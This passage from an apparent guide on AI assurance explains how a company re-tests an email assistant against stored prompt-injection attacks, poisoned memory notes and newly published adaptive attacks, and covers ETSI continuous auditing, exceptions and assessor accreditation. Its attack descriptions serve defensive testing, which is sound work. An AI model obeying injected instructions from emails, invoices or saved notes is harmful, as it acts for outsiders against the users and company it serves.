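The email company can watch for silent changes by sending the assistant the same 500 stored attacks every week. If the success rate rose from almost nothing to 1 per cent, and the attempts were independent, the company would see at least one success in 99 per cent of weekly tests. A rise to 0.1 per cent would show up in only 39 per cent of them, so a small change could go unnoticed for weeks.

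#### New data and new tools

The assistant's documents change every day, too often to run a security test after each change. It is more practical to re-test when the assistant gets a new source of documents, especially one that outsiders can write to, such as a portal where suppliers upload invoices. Agents that save notes for later sessions need the same rule, because a poisoned note could take effect weeks after the email that caused it.

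A new tool may invalidate an earlier pass even if the attack success rate stays the same. Suppose the company lets the assistant pay invoices, and each successful hostile email then costs ten times as much. The limit falls back to 0.27 per cent. A test of 108 attempts with no successful attacks was enough for the old limit, but the new one requires about ten times as many attempts.

#### A newly published attack

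A new attack can make an earlier pass worthless even if the product hasn't changed, as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed. Someone at the company has to follow research and suppliers' notices and decide whether each new attack could work on the assistant. If it could, the testers should adapt it to the product before trying it, because a direct copy may fail for trivial reasons.

The triggers can go into the baseline in this form:

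| Change | How staff can notice it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or retraining | The weights have a new hash | All tests of the model's behaviour, including privacy |
| Compression | The weights have a new hash | The same tests, on the compressed file |
| Provider's update | A notice from the provider, or a worse result in the weekly test | The stored set at once; live testing for a new version or a worse result |
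| New source of documents | The list of approved sources has changed | Injection tests through that source |
| New tool or wider permission | The list of tools has a new hash | The gateway check and the harm estimate, then a test against the new limit |
| New attack | A named employee follows publications | That attack, adapted to the product |

### What continuous auditing can automate

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes how to repeat such checks automatically. ETSI argues that AI systems change too often for an occasional audit.

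An organisation first collects the requirements that apply to its system. It identifies the risks, turns each requirement into a metric with a threshold, and specifies how and how often software will measure it. It records all this in a file that people and programs can read. The software then gathers evidence, compares the results with the thresholds, and updates the system's status. It repeats the cycle whenever the organisation deploys a new model, at planned intervals, and after events such as a security anomaly. If a result misses its threshold, the organisation must revoke or adjust the status.

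ETSI's first example is a hypothetical assistant that summarises customers' support tickets. Its outputs and logs should contain no personal data, but the permitted leak rate is 0.5 per cent because detection tools raise false alarms. A scanner measures 0.3 per cent, so the assistant passes. ETSI gives no sample size for this result, although the specification elsewhere requires organisations to identify sources of uncertainty. If the scanner found 3 leaks in 1,000 outputs, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the leak rate would be about 0.77 per cent, so the test would not show that the assistant meets the limit. A larger sample with the same measured rate, such as 30 leaks in 10,000 outputs, would lower the bound to about 0.41 per cent, which is within the limit.

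The second example concerns data drift, a gradual difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. ETSI measures drift in a sales forecaster with the population stability index:

PSI = sum over all groups of (share now − share in training) × ln(share now ÷ share in training)

The employer could use this index for its résumé classifier. If engineers made up half of the applicants in the training data and now make up three quarters, the PSI is 0.27. The forecaster in ETSI's example also has a PSI of 0.27, which is above its limit of 0.20. Its status therefore becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and its owner has eight days to retrain it. For the résumé classifier, a high PSI would mean that the old tests covered a different mix of applicants, but it wouldn't show that anyone is attacking the model.

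Software can check much of the email company's baseline by recomputing hashes, comparing tool lists, trying forbidden actions at the gateway and running the stored attacks. Some automated attackers can also search for new attacks, but passing automated tests can't replace testing by skilled people, who broke defences that the automated search by Nasr and colleagues did not break.

The specification also allows one assessment to query another. A company that rents a model could have its software retrieve the provider's latest results and update its own assessment status when they change. ETSI also envisages a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke as evidence arrives. Practical evidence is still limited. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method in a proof of concept on one system that answers questions about medical images.

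Under ETSI's criteria, a risk that the organisation has accepted is no longer part of the assessment. The email company could accept the risk of prompt injection, remove it from the file and still report that its assistant conforms. A baseline should require every status report to list the accepted risks.

### Exceptions, expiry dates and maintenance

Sometimes a company will want to keep using a product that has failed its test. Suppose a new attack raises the assistant's measured rate to 6 per cent, above the 2.7 per cent limit, but hundreds of employees depend on the assistant. The company could grant a 30-day exception and have an employee approve every message before the assistant sends it. The record should give the failed result, the reason for the exception, the temporary safeguard and the person who accepted the risk. ETSI requires each system to have a named owner with authority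 to allocate resources and accept risks.

An exception should end automatically. After the 30 days, the gateway should withdraw the assistant's permission to send mail unless the owner has renewed it. Otherwise a temporary exception can easily last for years because nobody remembers to close it.

Test results should also expire after a set period, because triggers work only for changes that somebody notices. The length of that period is a judgement, but six months might suit a live test of a high-tier system such as the email assistant, and a year might be enough for the résumé classifier. Either result should expire sooner if a trigger occurs.

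The baseline also needs an owner to collect objections and publish revisions, as CIS and DISA do for their server guides. A quarterly schedule like DISA's would be fast enough for updating settings but too slow for updating attacks. The owner could keep the attack set in a separate document with its own version number, add to it whenever necessary, and retire attacks that every product resists. Testers would then report the versions of both the baseline and the attack set with each result. For an in-house baseline, the security staff could do this work. The team that builds the assistant could propose changes but shouldn't approve them, because it benefits from an easier test.

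### Who is competent to assess a model

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives the personal views of staff at Germany's accreditation body, which checks whether testing and certification organisations are competent. They argue that inspecting an AI product once is inconclusive, especially if the product keeps learning or its workings are opaque. In their view, an assessor should also examine how the organisation behind the product handles changes and unexpected events, and should keep checking the system while it is in use.

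Different accreditations cover different parts of that work. A body accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products, can assess both the technology and the organisation behind it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers management systems, so a body with only this accreditation isn't competent to judge the technology unless it also demonstrates knowledge of the product. Inspection bodies accredited under ISO/IEC 17020 can judge the technology but aren't competent to assess management systems. A buyer should check which standard the certificate's issuer is accredited under.

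Many AI products will have no outside assessor. Under the AI Act, providers of stand-alone hiring software assess their own systems, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that under this procedure the quality system is assessed only once. An employer who buys a résumé classifier therefore can't infer from its legal conformity that an independent tester has attacked the classifier.

Kuch and Kirmes argue in *AI Certification* that certification procedures are largely in place, but the tools for testing AI are still under development. Accreditation can establish that an assessor is impartial and keeps proper records. To find out whether the assessor's staff can break an email assistant, the company should ask for examples of their earlier attacks and give them the weakened copy to attack.

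Some weaknesses in an assessment are visible without any technical work:

- The product has a perfect score on an old, public attack set, and nobody tried anything new.
- The report gives percentages without the number of attempts.
- Thousands of attacks turn out to be a few tricks in different words.
- Nobody recorded the threshold or the stopping rule before testing began.
- The testers attacked the model alone, but the company deployed it with tools and access to private files.
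- A program judged every result, and no person checked a sample.
- The certificate has no expiry date and doesn't say which changes would end it.
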